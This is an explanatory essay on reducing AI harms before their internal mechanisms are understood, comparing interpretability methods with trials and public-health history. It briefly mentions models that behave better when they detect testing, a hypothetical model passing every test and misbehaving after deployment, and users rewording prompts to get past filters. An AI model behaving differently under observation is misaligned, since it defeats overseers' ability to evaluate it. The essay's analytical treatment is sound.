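# Reducing harm from AI before its mechanisms are understood

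## What counts as a mechanism and what counts as a remedy

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce text that harms the reader or helps one person harm another. Developers respond by retraining the model, filtering its output or changing the product around it, usually without knowing what computation inside the model produced the harmful text. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. It is still an open question how much harm developers can prevent before that research succeeds, and the answer affects how people who work on AI safety should spend their time.

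Some people write to ChatGPT during episodes of psychosis or mania, or while thinking about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an attempt to improve the replies they get. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and some by rating the model's. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies, retrained the model to follow them, and added features such as reminders to take a break. It estimated that replies falling short of the guides became 65% to 80% less common, depending on the topic. An automated grader passed 92% of the new model's replies on a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% of the previous version's.

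These figures describe replies and do not show whether people came to less harm, and the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also does not explain what changed inside the model, much as a doctor might see patients improve on a drug without anyone knowing how it works.

### How a language model is built

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units, or neurons, with connections between them whose strengths are called weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights. It adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes in training, so that the model's performance improves, according to the *International AI Safety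 Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Post-training then turns the base model into a product. Developers give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Alignment training, such as OpenAI's retraining for distressed users, is the part of this work meant to make a model behave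 as its developers intend.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can read it, which makes it useful for oversight, but the text is different from the computation that produced it.

A model's computation consists of arithmetic on activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a given text. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input. In the usual design, the model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to those numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of these numbers, change some of them and run the model again, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain.

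*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the difficulty of finding a model's mechanisms to the fact that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The numbers it learns have no labels. A natural first step is to find out what each neuron responds to, and this works for some neurons, but many others respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans. A common hypothesis is that a model stores many more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons, though the paper notes that such mixed neurons can also arise when there are enough dimensions. Some of what a model represents may have no human name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) adds that a network does not divide naturally into its neurons or layers, so even the right unit of analysis is uncertain.

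A full record of a model's activations is a copy of its computation and is no easier to understand than the original. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to give a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps, a standard that few explanations in medicine would meet.

### Three levels of mechanism

The mechanism of a harm is the chain of causes that produces it. With a language model that chain is long, and people who complain that nobody understands the mechanism may mean different parts of it.

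The last part is the **route to people**, meaning how an output comes to hurt someone. If a chatbot goes along with a user's delusion, does the delusion get worse? For which users, and after how many conversations? *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) treats such questions as epidemiology, using a framework from research on air pollution. It separates personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for health advice, from ambient exposure, which reaches people whether or not they use AI, for example when a hospital's software decides how long they wait. The paper sketches a study that would track chatbot use among adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no history of depression and count new depressive episodes over 12 months. As in other studies of habits, it would be hard to isolate the effect, because teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots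 and time with a chatbot displaces other activities. A less familiar difficulty is that the company may update the chatbot during the study. Researchers could work on all of these problems without access to the model's weights or activations.

The **cause in training** lies further back, in the data or reward that gave the model the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared outputs from reinforcement learning, written for the same task, with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the versions with creatures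 higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

This did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins when the Nerdy personality was off. Staff tracked mentions during training and saw them rise by nearly the same proportion with the personality on and off. Their explanation is that the habit spread, helped by the reuse of the model's own outputs as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the company added an instruction to the prompt in its coding tool to reduce that model's mentions of goblins.

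The investigators used outputs, scores and training data to identify a cause well enough to act on it. OpenAI does not describe any inspection of activations. Even someone with no idea where the goblins came from could have added the prompt instruction.

The remaining level, which interpretability researchers study, is the **computation inside the model**, meaning which activations, passing through which layers, turned a particular message into a particular reply. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism at this level as the organisation of activations, the units that make them up and the operations on them that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often draw it as a circuit, a diagram of the parts involved and how information flows between them. In the goblin case, the mechanism at this level is whatever in the network made a metaphor about a goblin more probable than one about a spanner,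 and nobody needed to know it to remove the reward.

Understanding a mechanism and doing interpretability are different activities, and the difference is clearest when the cause lies in training. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that because humans write the training objective, a researcher can start from something already understood and reason forward to the behaviour it is likely to produce, much as a biologist explains a wing by what flight demands. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) likewise treats the data a model learned from and the model's internal workings as separate sources of explanation. Barez and colleagues also exclude methods that attribute a behaviour to particular training examples from their definition of mechanistic analysis, because such methods can bypass the internal computation.

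Findings at one level can inform another. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers use internal analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check. But someone who knows which reward caused a habit still does not know how the network stores it or what else the reward changed. That gap hardly matters with goblins, but it would matter more if the habit were deceiving users.

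### Remedies, and the methods behind them

A mitigation is any action meant to make a harm rarer or less severe, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Retraining a model and linking to a crisis helpline are both mitigations. A population-level intervention is applied to a whole group and judged by the change in how often harm occurs in that group. OpenAI's retraining comes close, since it changed the default model for everyone at once, but the company judged it by how often the model gave bad replies rather than by how often users were harmed.

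Developers choose and check mitigations with two families of methods. Behavioural, or black-box, methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. The simplest example is a test suite, a fixed set of prompts with a rule or grader that decides whether each reply is acceptable. The tester sees the model's outputs for a finite number of inputs and has to guess about the rest. Another example is an output filter, a separate program that checks what the model has written and blocks it if it looks harmful.

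Behavioural methods involve intervening on a model, not just observing it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that changing a prompt and watching the result is a causal intervention, like altering an activation, but at a different level of the system. For example, a tester who changes one word in a prompt and sees refusals vanish has learned that the wording affects whether the model refuses.

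Internal methods, or white-box methods, read or change the numbers a model computes while it works. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, say, a researcher runs the model on many texts, some with deception and some without, records the activations *h* each time, and fits a formula such as

probability of deception = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

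Here *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted probe can score new texts as the model processes them. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

With a probe the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for cases where nobody does. It breaks activations into many components, each meant to stand for one concept. Formally, it approximates *h* as *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* says how much of each direction is present. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than *h* has numbers. Training adjusts the tool to make the following quantity small:

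‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term measures how badly the reconstruction misses the original. The second is the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. The result is a short list of active components for each token. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a given component most strongly and proposes a name for it, such as "praise" or "bank, in the financial sense". The name is a hypothesis, which researchers test by turning the component up or down and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

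Methods that read or alter a model's internals can be useful without explaining how the model works. A probe can serve as an alarm for someone who doesn't understand the mechanism behind what it detects, just as a smoke detector does for someone who knows nothing about combustion. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by altering activations falls far short of identifying the mechanism behind it. In their example, researchers have found a single direction in a model's activations that pushes it towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that also govern refusal may remain undiscovered.

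### Why the comparison with public health matters

Public health supplies the best-known precedents for acting first and explaining later, such as John Snow's work on cholera and the case against smoking. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes monitoring AI systems in a similar way. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) cites the medical examples of general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and lithium, which they still use that way. It adds that people who deploy what nobody understands lose some of their ability to anticipate the consequences and correct them.

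Explaining a remedy that already works also takes money and researchers' time that could go toward finding the next one. Governments face a similar choice. Early action may turn out to be useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma.

AI models are easier to study than cholera in some ways and harder in others. Developers can copy a model, retrain it and run it again on exactly the same input, which no epidemiologist can do with a patient. But some models now distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave better during the test, a problem John Snow did not face when he studied cholera.

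How far the comparison holds affects how laboratories and funders should divide their effort. If developers can find and reduce most serious harms by working on behaviour and its causes in training, interpretability can proceed at the pace of a basic science. If some of the worst harms give no sign in a model's behaviour until it is too late, better test suites will not catch them, and the case for funding interpretability now is much stronger. The answer may differ from one harm to another. Clinicians can find and count bad replies to distressed users by reading transcripts, but if a model behaved well in every test and badly afterwards, the test transcripts would show nothing wrong.

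## What a trial can establish without a mechanism

Suppose a company adds a safeguard to its chatbot, and harm among its users falls the next month. The safeguard may have caused the fall, but so may the school holidays or the departure of a few troubled users. The company can't rerun the month for the same users without the safeguard to find out. *The ethics of clinical trials* describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient who improves on a drug might have recovered anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and they need no theory of how the treatment works.

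### Why random assignment works

Each user has two possible outcomes, one with the safeguard and one without, and a researcher only ever sees one of them. In ordinary life, which one she sees depends on the user. Cautious people may be more likely to switch a safeguard on, and they may also come to less harm whatever they do. If a coin toss decides who gets the safeguard, cautious users are equally likely to land in either group. So are users who differ in ways that nobody has thought of. Apart from luck, then, each group stands in for the whole population, and the difference between the groups estimates this quantity:

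E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

Here Y is 1 if a user comes to harm and 0 if not, X is 1 if the user has the safeguard and 0 if not, and E is the average over the population. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody set X rather than merely observing it. The formula is the rate of harm if everyone had the safeguard, minus the rate if nobody had it. A negative result means the safeguard reduces harm on average, and no term in the formula refers to how it does so.

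Without the "do", the formula would compare people who happened to have the safeguard with people who happened not to, which can give a badly wrong answer. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. One study compared the records of 2,656 women who took it with those of 3,437 who did not, and the therapy seemed to reduce deaths from every cause except cancer. Researchers also proposed a mechanism, in which oestrogen lowers blood lipids and widens blood vessels. Then a large randomised trial suggested that the therapy was harmful, at least for women over 60. Earlier research had also found that women who did not take hormones were more likely to be murdered. Hormones are very unlikely to prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

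Randomisation has limits even when done perfectly. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, drawing on work by Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright, points out that it balances the groups only on average over many trials, so a single small trial can be lopsided. Cartwright describes an ideal trial in which every other cause of the outcome is spread equally between the groups. *Randomized controlled trials versus rough set analysis* notes that nobody knows how close a real trial comes to this ideal. Checking would require a complete list of the other causes. A company with millions of users can run a trial large enough to make a serious chance imbalance very unlikely. But the trial still measures an average effect, which may be of little use when a treatment affects people in very different ways.

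### What the average leaves out

Imagine a safeguard that cuts harm by 4 cases per 1,000 people in user group A and raises it by 4 per 1,000 in group B. The company tests it on a population that is 80% A:

0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (+4) = −2.4

The trial correctly reports a fall of 2.4 per 1,000. In a million such users, the safeguard prevents 3,200 cases in group A and causes 800 in group B. The company then launches it in a country where only 30% of users belong to group A:

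0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × (+4) = +1.6

The safeguard now adds 1,600 cases per million, although its effect within each group is unchanged. It adds cases overall whenever group A makes up less than half the population. Nobody could tell this from the trial's headline figure of −2.4 alone, because a safeguard that helped everybody slightly would produce the same figure.

Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that a cause usually needs other causes alongside it to produce its effect, so its strength depends on how common those other causes are. For example, if the safeguard cuts conversations short and this hurts only people who have nobody else to talk to, its average effect would depend partly on how many of them use the product.

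Medicine has many examples of trial results that did not hold for every group of patients, and *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes several. A European trial of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck appeared to show about a 0.5% increase in mortality, but a later analysis found a benefit for patients whose arteries had narrowed severely. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine use. A dengue vaccine protected children who had already had the infection but put others at greater risk.

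The company in the example could have avoided its mistake without learning why the safeguard hurts group B. It needed to suspect that the two groups differed, measure the effect in each, count how many people from each group lived in the new country, and then do the sums above. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, turn this reasoning into a formal method. A researcher draws a diagram of the causes, marks where two populations may differ, and applies rules to find out whether an experiment's result carries over and what extra data that would require. Drawing the diagram takes knowledge that a trial alone does not supply. For a chatbot, though, that knowledge would mostly be about how the chatbot affects people, and would not involve its activations.

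### Hill's nine viewpoints

Researchers often cannot run a trial. No ethics committee, for example, would let them randomly assign teenagers to thirty years of smoking. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had designed the trial of the antibiotic streptomycin often called the first randomised trial in medicine, addressed this problem in *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), a lecture to specialists in occupational disease. He asked what people should consider before deciding that an association is causal. His practical question was whether changing the environment would change how often the disease occurs. Explaining how might take a great deal of research, and he did not think that people always had to wait for it.

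| Viewpoint | Question | Hill's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers not specially exposed to tar or mineral oil |
| Consistency | Do different researchers, places and methods agree? | 36 inquiries linked smoking and lung cancer, 29 looking back and 7 following people forward |
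| Specificity | Does the association stop at certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had too many cancers of the lung and nose, and no excess elsewhere |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | A dustier workplace should have more illness |
| Plausibility | Does known biology offer a way for it to happen? | Biology gave no support to the evidence against rubella |
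| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit the known facts of the disease? | Lung cancer rose over the same generation as smoking |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | An employer reduces the dust or changes the oil |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence would count against another drug in pregnancy |

Hill regarded none of the nine as indispensable. He said it would help if a suspected cause were biologically plausible, "but this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because people can judge plausibility only by the biology of their own day. Body lice spread typhus, but a nineteenth-century essayist he quoted thought it absurd that a ship's passenger might catch it from the vermin on other people's bodies.

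Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer and eleven of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when about one death and a fraction of one would have been expected at national rates. Men who joined after 1923 had no excess of either cancer. Something had changed at the refinery that year, long before anyone recognised a hazard, and the managers had apparently removed it by accident. When Hill spoke, nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he still counted the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

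Hill also wanted the standard of evidence to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence and replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. By that standard, a reminder to take a break from a chatbot needs little evidence. A rule that stops the chatbot from discussing suicide at all needs much more, because it might end conversations that were helping people.

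Hill still used what he knew of a mechanism to judge how far a result would hold. *Protocol* (2025), a plan for a review of research on face masks, notes that he did not treat the good results of his own streptomycin trial as settling whether the drug worked, because bacteria can become resistant to it. In his lecture, he argued only that people do not have to know the mechanism before they act.

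### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Russo and Williamson (2007) ask for more than Hill did. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, they argue that a causal claim needs both evidence of difference-making, which shows that the outcome changes with the supposed cause, as in a trial, and evidence of a mechanism linking the two. They cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that disinfecting doctors' hands reduced deaths from childbed fever. His colleagues did not accept this until germ theory explained it. Russo and Williamson also argue that a correlation with no plausible mechanism is probably spurious, like the one between storks and births.

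Howick thinks the history shows the opposite, since mothers died while doctors waited for a theory. Medicine has also accepted many treatments on comparative studies alone. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and surgeons today suppress the tremors of Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, though nobody knows for certain how the electrodes work. Having both kinds of evidence doesn't keep out bad treatments either. Bloodletting had poor evidence of both kinds, since its mechanism came from the theory of the four humours and doctors had only watched patients recover after it.

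*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) raises a further problem with the thesis by asking whether it describes what doctors do or prescribes what they should do. As a description it may be accurate, but Semmelweis's colleagues could still have been wrong. As a rule, it implies that if germ theory had never come along, doctors today could rationally dismiss handwashing however much evidence supported it. Everyday knowledge of causes doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism either. Turkish drinkers knew for centuries that water turns raki cloudy, with no idea why. The chapter agrees with the mechanist that to say A causes B is to say that some mechanism connects them, but a person can have good reason to believe this without knowing what the mechanism is.

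Williamson replied to Howick that the thesis mainly requires evidence that a linking mechanism exists, which a randomised trial could supply. This reading makes the thesis easier to accept, but it also removes most of the reason to withhold a treatment that has done well in trials. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) finds the thesis ambiguous in several ways and defends only two weaker versions.

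Even Howick allows a modest version, that trials and mechanisms go wrong for different reasons, so a claim supported by both is less likely to be false. Having both matters most when the trials are poor or when researchers have tried many interventions. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (2022) makes this case about the pandemic, when researchers tested so many existing drugs that some were bound to look effective by chance, and recommends asking for support from a mechanism in such conditions. A laboratory that tries fifty safeguards against one test suite and keeps the highest scorer runs the same risk, though it could also guard against a chance result by retesting the chosen safeguard on new prompts.

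### When a mechanism counts as evidence

Howick counts knowledge of mechanisms as evidence that a treatment works only when it supports a chain of inference from the treatment, through every relevant mechanism, to an outcome that patients care about. A correct description of a mechanism is not enough on its own. He requires researchers to have identified the mechanisms that link treatment to outcome and established how they behave when someone intervenes, with no obvious gaps. He also requires the inference to allow for these mechanisms being complex and working only with some probability.

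Howick thinks radiotherapy for large goitres passes this test. A goitre is a swelling in the neck that can obstruct the airway. Good evidence showed that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and it takes little theory to see that a wider airway makes breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway, which found the expected result, and Howick doubts that it was ethically justified.

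Drugs for irregular heartbeat failed the same standard. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In a randomised trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2% of those taking a placebo. Every step in the doctors' reasoning had looked sound, but the drugs also set off some other mechanism that nobody suspected. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

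Howick's standard is hard for interpretability research to meet. A researcher might strengthen a direction in a model's activations and see the model become gentler with distressed users. That would establish one link in the chain from the intervention to users' well-being. She would still have to show that the change does nothing harmful elsewhere in the network, and that gentler replies leave people better off.

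Howick and colleagues are also sceptical that mechanisms help much with the problem of groups A and B, where the hope is that someone who knows why a safeguard works can predict where it will fail. They cite a puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Steel, the extrapolator's circle. To know that a new population shares the mechanism, a researcher has to study the mechanism in that population, and by then she hardly needs the original trial. They accept that mechanisms help in some well-understood cases. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm people whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan can tell the two apart. Likewise, the liver clears benoxaprofen from the body and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors should have suspected the danger before the drug went on sale.

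### The dispute over black box epidemiology

Epidemiologists had a similar dispute in the 1990s over studies that linked an exposure to a disease and treated everything in between as a black box. *In Defense of Black Box Epidemiology* (Savitz, 1994) considers a hypothetical well-run study that finds a clear association, with more disease at higher exposure. It asks whether people should read the study itself differently if laboratory work supports the finding, if nobody has done any laboratory work, or if scientists have repeatedly tried and failed to find a mechanism.

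Savitz (2021), in *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, argues that a study's validity depends only on its methods, and that biology is separate evidence to weigh alongside the study in reaching an overall verdict. When some studies linked power lines to cancer, physicists objected that the findings must be wrong because they contradicted established physics. Savitz answers that if the findings were wrong, the studies had to have a flaw such as biased selection or poor measurement. A conflict with physics could give people a reason to look for such a flaw, but would not itself be a flaw in the studies.

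Petr Skrabanek, a doctor and fierce critic of the field, replied in the same journal that black box epidemiology was not science. Researchers had spent twenty years and 35 studies on coffee and bladder cancer without finding a clinically important association. He compared the method to a television viewer who dislikes a programme and turns off the set. The viewer needs no knowledge of electronics, only of where the switch is, but the epidemiologist, Skrabanek wrote, does not know where it is or whether it works.

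The comparison is a good one, and it counts much more against studies that only observe people than against experiments, in which researchers press the switch and watch the screen. Mayo and Spanos (2004), in *When Can Risk-Factor Epidemiology Provide Reliable Tests?*, separate two ways in which an observed association can mislead: it may not be genuine, or it may be genuine but have several competing causal explanations. Repetition helps with the first problem, and random assignment helps with the second. Developers can easily do both when they study how a model responds to a prompt or a change in training. They have a harder time studying how the model's behavior affects people, where much of the evidence still comes from observing who uses chatbots and how they fare.

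### When people respond to the policy

Even a causal relationship can stop holding. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward describes causal relationships as invariant under intervention, meaning that they continue to hold when somebody changes the cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so that relationship is not causal. Invariance also comes in degrees. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight becomes too great. Similarly, a trial shows only that a relationship holds for the intervention the researchers made, under the conditions in which they made it.

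In economics, a policy can itself change the conditions. Robert Lucas made this point, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). For years, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect high inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas concluded that data from an old policy are a poor guide to the effects of a new one unless the forecaster understands how people make decisions.

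Howick and colleagues describe a similar case involving a food programme. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, severe malnutrition among young children fell by at least a third after the introduction of a package that included extra food and nutrition education for mothers. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often used the food to replace food they would have bought, so it fed other relatives. The project also aimed its teaching at mothers, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household.

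People also respond to AI safeguards. If a filter blocks certain requests, some users will reword them and share the wording that works. A trial on a small share of accounts may end before this happens, and so overstate how well the filter will work once everyone has it. Developers can also break a previously observed pattern by changing how they train models. Suppose models that score well on a safety test have tended to cause less harm. If a developer then trains a model directly on that test, its score will rise, but a higher score may no longer mean less harm.

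Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions behind the pattern. Howick and colleagues suggest an easier one for medicine: introduce a treatment slowly, observe systematically and adjust. This approach suits software because a developer can withdraw a safeguard within hours. It works less well if the harm appears late or is too severe to allow even once.

### The same debate about AI

The philosopher Alex London applied the medical argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), replying to critics who said doctors should not rely on systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. He argued that doctors routinely rely on unexplained treatments, and rightly, because medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong. If a system is demonstrably more accurate, it makes little sense, in his view, to prefer a less accurate one because it comes with an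 explanation. But he added that people should use such systems only for the specific tasks they have been tested on.

That condition is hard to meet for a chatbot that people consult about everything. Companies also update their models every few months, whereas a pill stays the same from year to year. And doctors trust an unexplained drug because trials have measured its effects on patients, while AI developers usually measure a model's replies rather than its effects on users. Measuring only replies could miss serious harm, much as the heart drugs corrected patients' heartbeats as intended but killed some of them.

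Tempest-Walters's proposal for an epidemiology of AI shows how much of this work remains. A language model would score the advice that professionals get from AI against the relevant rules and evidence, and researchers would then look for links between low scores and bad outcomes. Nobody has yet tested for those links. The model doing the scoring is also the same kind of system as the AI being scored. Epidemiologists had trouble with their instruments too, and could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after a US government programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common standard. So the best reply to London is that AI lacks the trials that justify medicine in using treatments whose mechanisms are unknown. Better outcome studies would answer that objection, with or without progress in interpretability.

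Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that people are often right to use answers they cannot explain. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he worries about what happens as such answers accumulate, a result he calls intellectual debt. One unexplained drug is manageable, but patients take several at once, and without a theory the only way to learn how drugs interact is to test them together. Ten drugs make 45 pairs to test, and the number rises to 4,950 for a hundred drugs. AI systems also interact, because one system's output becomes another's input. Zittrain recalls two Amazon sellers whose pricing programs would each have been harmless alone, but reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology book into the millions of dollars.

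Unlike doctors, developers can partly solve the problem of interactions between safeguards by putting all of them in one product and testing it on randomly assigned users, without testing every pair. They can also explain some of a model's behavior without looking inside it, as OpenAI did when it traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward. Even with a full explanation, developers would still need to do most of the testing, since well-understood drugs have often surprised people. But a test of the whole product must be repeated after each update, and it will miss combinations of circumstances too rare to occur during the test.

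## Public health measures that worked before the mechanism was known

People who want to act on AI before anyone can explain it often cite John Snow, who traced cholera to contaminated water without knowing about the bacterium. Tempest-Walters cites him too, along with Hill, who linked smoking to lung cancer decades before biologists worked out the molecular details. However, Snow had a detailed theory of how cholera spread, and he used it to decide where to look. The people who reduced sudden infant deaths and Reye's syndrome had much less theory to guide them.

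### Cholera in south London

Snow, a London doctor, published his theory of cholera in 1849. As he explains in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), the disease starts in the gut and passes from person to person. He inferred that patients swallow some "morbid matter", which multiplies inside them and leaves in their excreta. Miners, who ate with unwashed hands in pits that had no privies, suffered badly. Doctors who washed their hands and ate nothing at the patient's house usually escaped. If Snow was right, sewage in drinking water should also spread the disease.

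Two companies supplied water to much of south London. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company had also drawn on a dirty stretch of the river, but between the cholera epidemics of 1849 and 1853 it moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton. In 1849 the districts it partly supplied had suffered somewhat more than those supplied only by Southwark and Vauxhall, but after the move they suffered less.

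Districts differ in many ways besides their water, so in 1854 Snow compared houses. The Southwark and Vauxhall company and the Lambeth company had once competed for customers, and both had pipes in the same streets, so neighbours often drank different water. This divided some 300,000 people, rich and poor, into two groups almost at random. To find out which company supplied each house where someone had died, Snow asked to see receipts for the water rate. He could also test the water for salt, since Southwark and Vauxhall's contained nearly 40 grains a gallon that summer and Lambeth's less than one.

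| Period in 1854 | Deaths per 100,000, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths per 100,000, Lambeth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July to 5 August | 107 | 8 |
| 6 to 26 August | 367 | 48 |
| 27 August to 4 November | 916 | 180 |

The gap narrowed from more than thirteenfold to about fivefold, as one would expect if people who caught cholera from the water then gave it to others at home.

The remedy was under way before Snow made this comparison, though the usual account is that his discovery led to it. The Lambeth company had already moved its intake, and in 1852 Parliament had ordered London's companies to stop using the tidal Thames, largely because the water was foul. When cholera returned to London in 1866, it struck mainly in the East End, where one company had let contaminated water into its supply.

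### Childbed fever in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis also started from a difference between two groups. Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics that admitted women on alternate days. Doctors and medical students staffed one, and midwives the other. In 1846, according to Semmelweis's 1861 book, 11.4% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and 2.8% in the midwives'. Neither bad air over the city nor crowding could explain the difference, because both clinics had the same air and the midwives' clinic was more crowded.

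In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife pricked him during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as the bodies of mothers who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to the women they examined, whereas midwives performed no autopsies. That May he made staff wash their hands in chlorinated lime, which he chose because it removed the smell of the dissecting room. In 1848 about 1.3% of mothers died in both the doctors' clinic and the midwives' clinic.

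Semmelweis was right that doctors carried childbed fever on their hands, but wrong that it came only from corpses. Later in 1847, doctors examined a woman with a discharging cancer and then other patients in the same row of beds, most of whom died. The doctors had washed after leaving the dissecting room, as his theory required, but not between living patients. Semmelweis then required them to wash between patients as well.

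### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. Doll and Hill then asked Britain's doctors how much they smoked, enrolled about 40,000 of them and tracked their deaths. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among the non-smokers and 1.66 per 1,000 among the heaviest smokers.

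The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that some inherited trait might make people want to smoke and also make them prone to cancer. Nobody could toss a coin to decide who smoked, so the objection was a fair one. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it with arithmetic. Suppose smoking does nothing and a hidden trait explains everything. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who have the trait and *p*₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. Let *r* be the risk of cancer with the trait and *s* the lower risk without it. Then

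(smokers' rate) / (non-smokers' rate) = [*p*₁*r* + (1 − *p*₁)*s*] / [*p*₀*r* + (1 − *p*₀)*s*] ≤ *p*₁/*p*₀

If smokers die of lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, and some unknown trait rather than smoking explains the whole difference, that trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Exactly nine times would be enough only if people without the trait never got the disease. For the heaviest smokers in the doctors' study, the trait would have to be more than twenty times as common. Nobody had found a trait remotely like that. This limit on what an unknown cause could explain can be worked out without knowing any of the biology.

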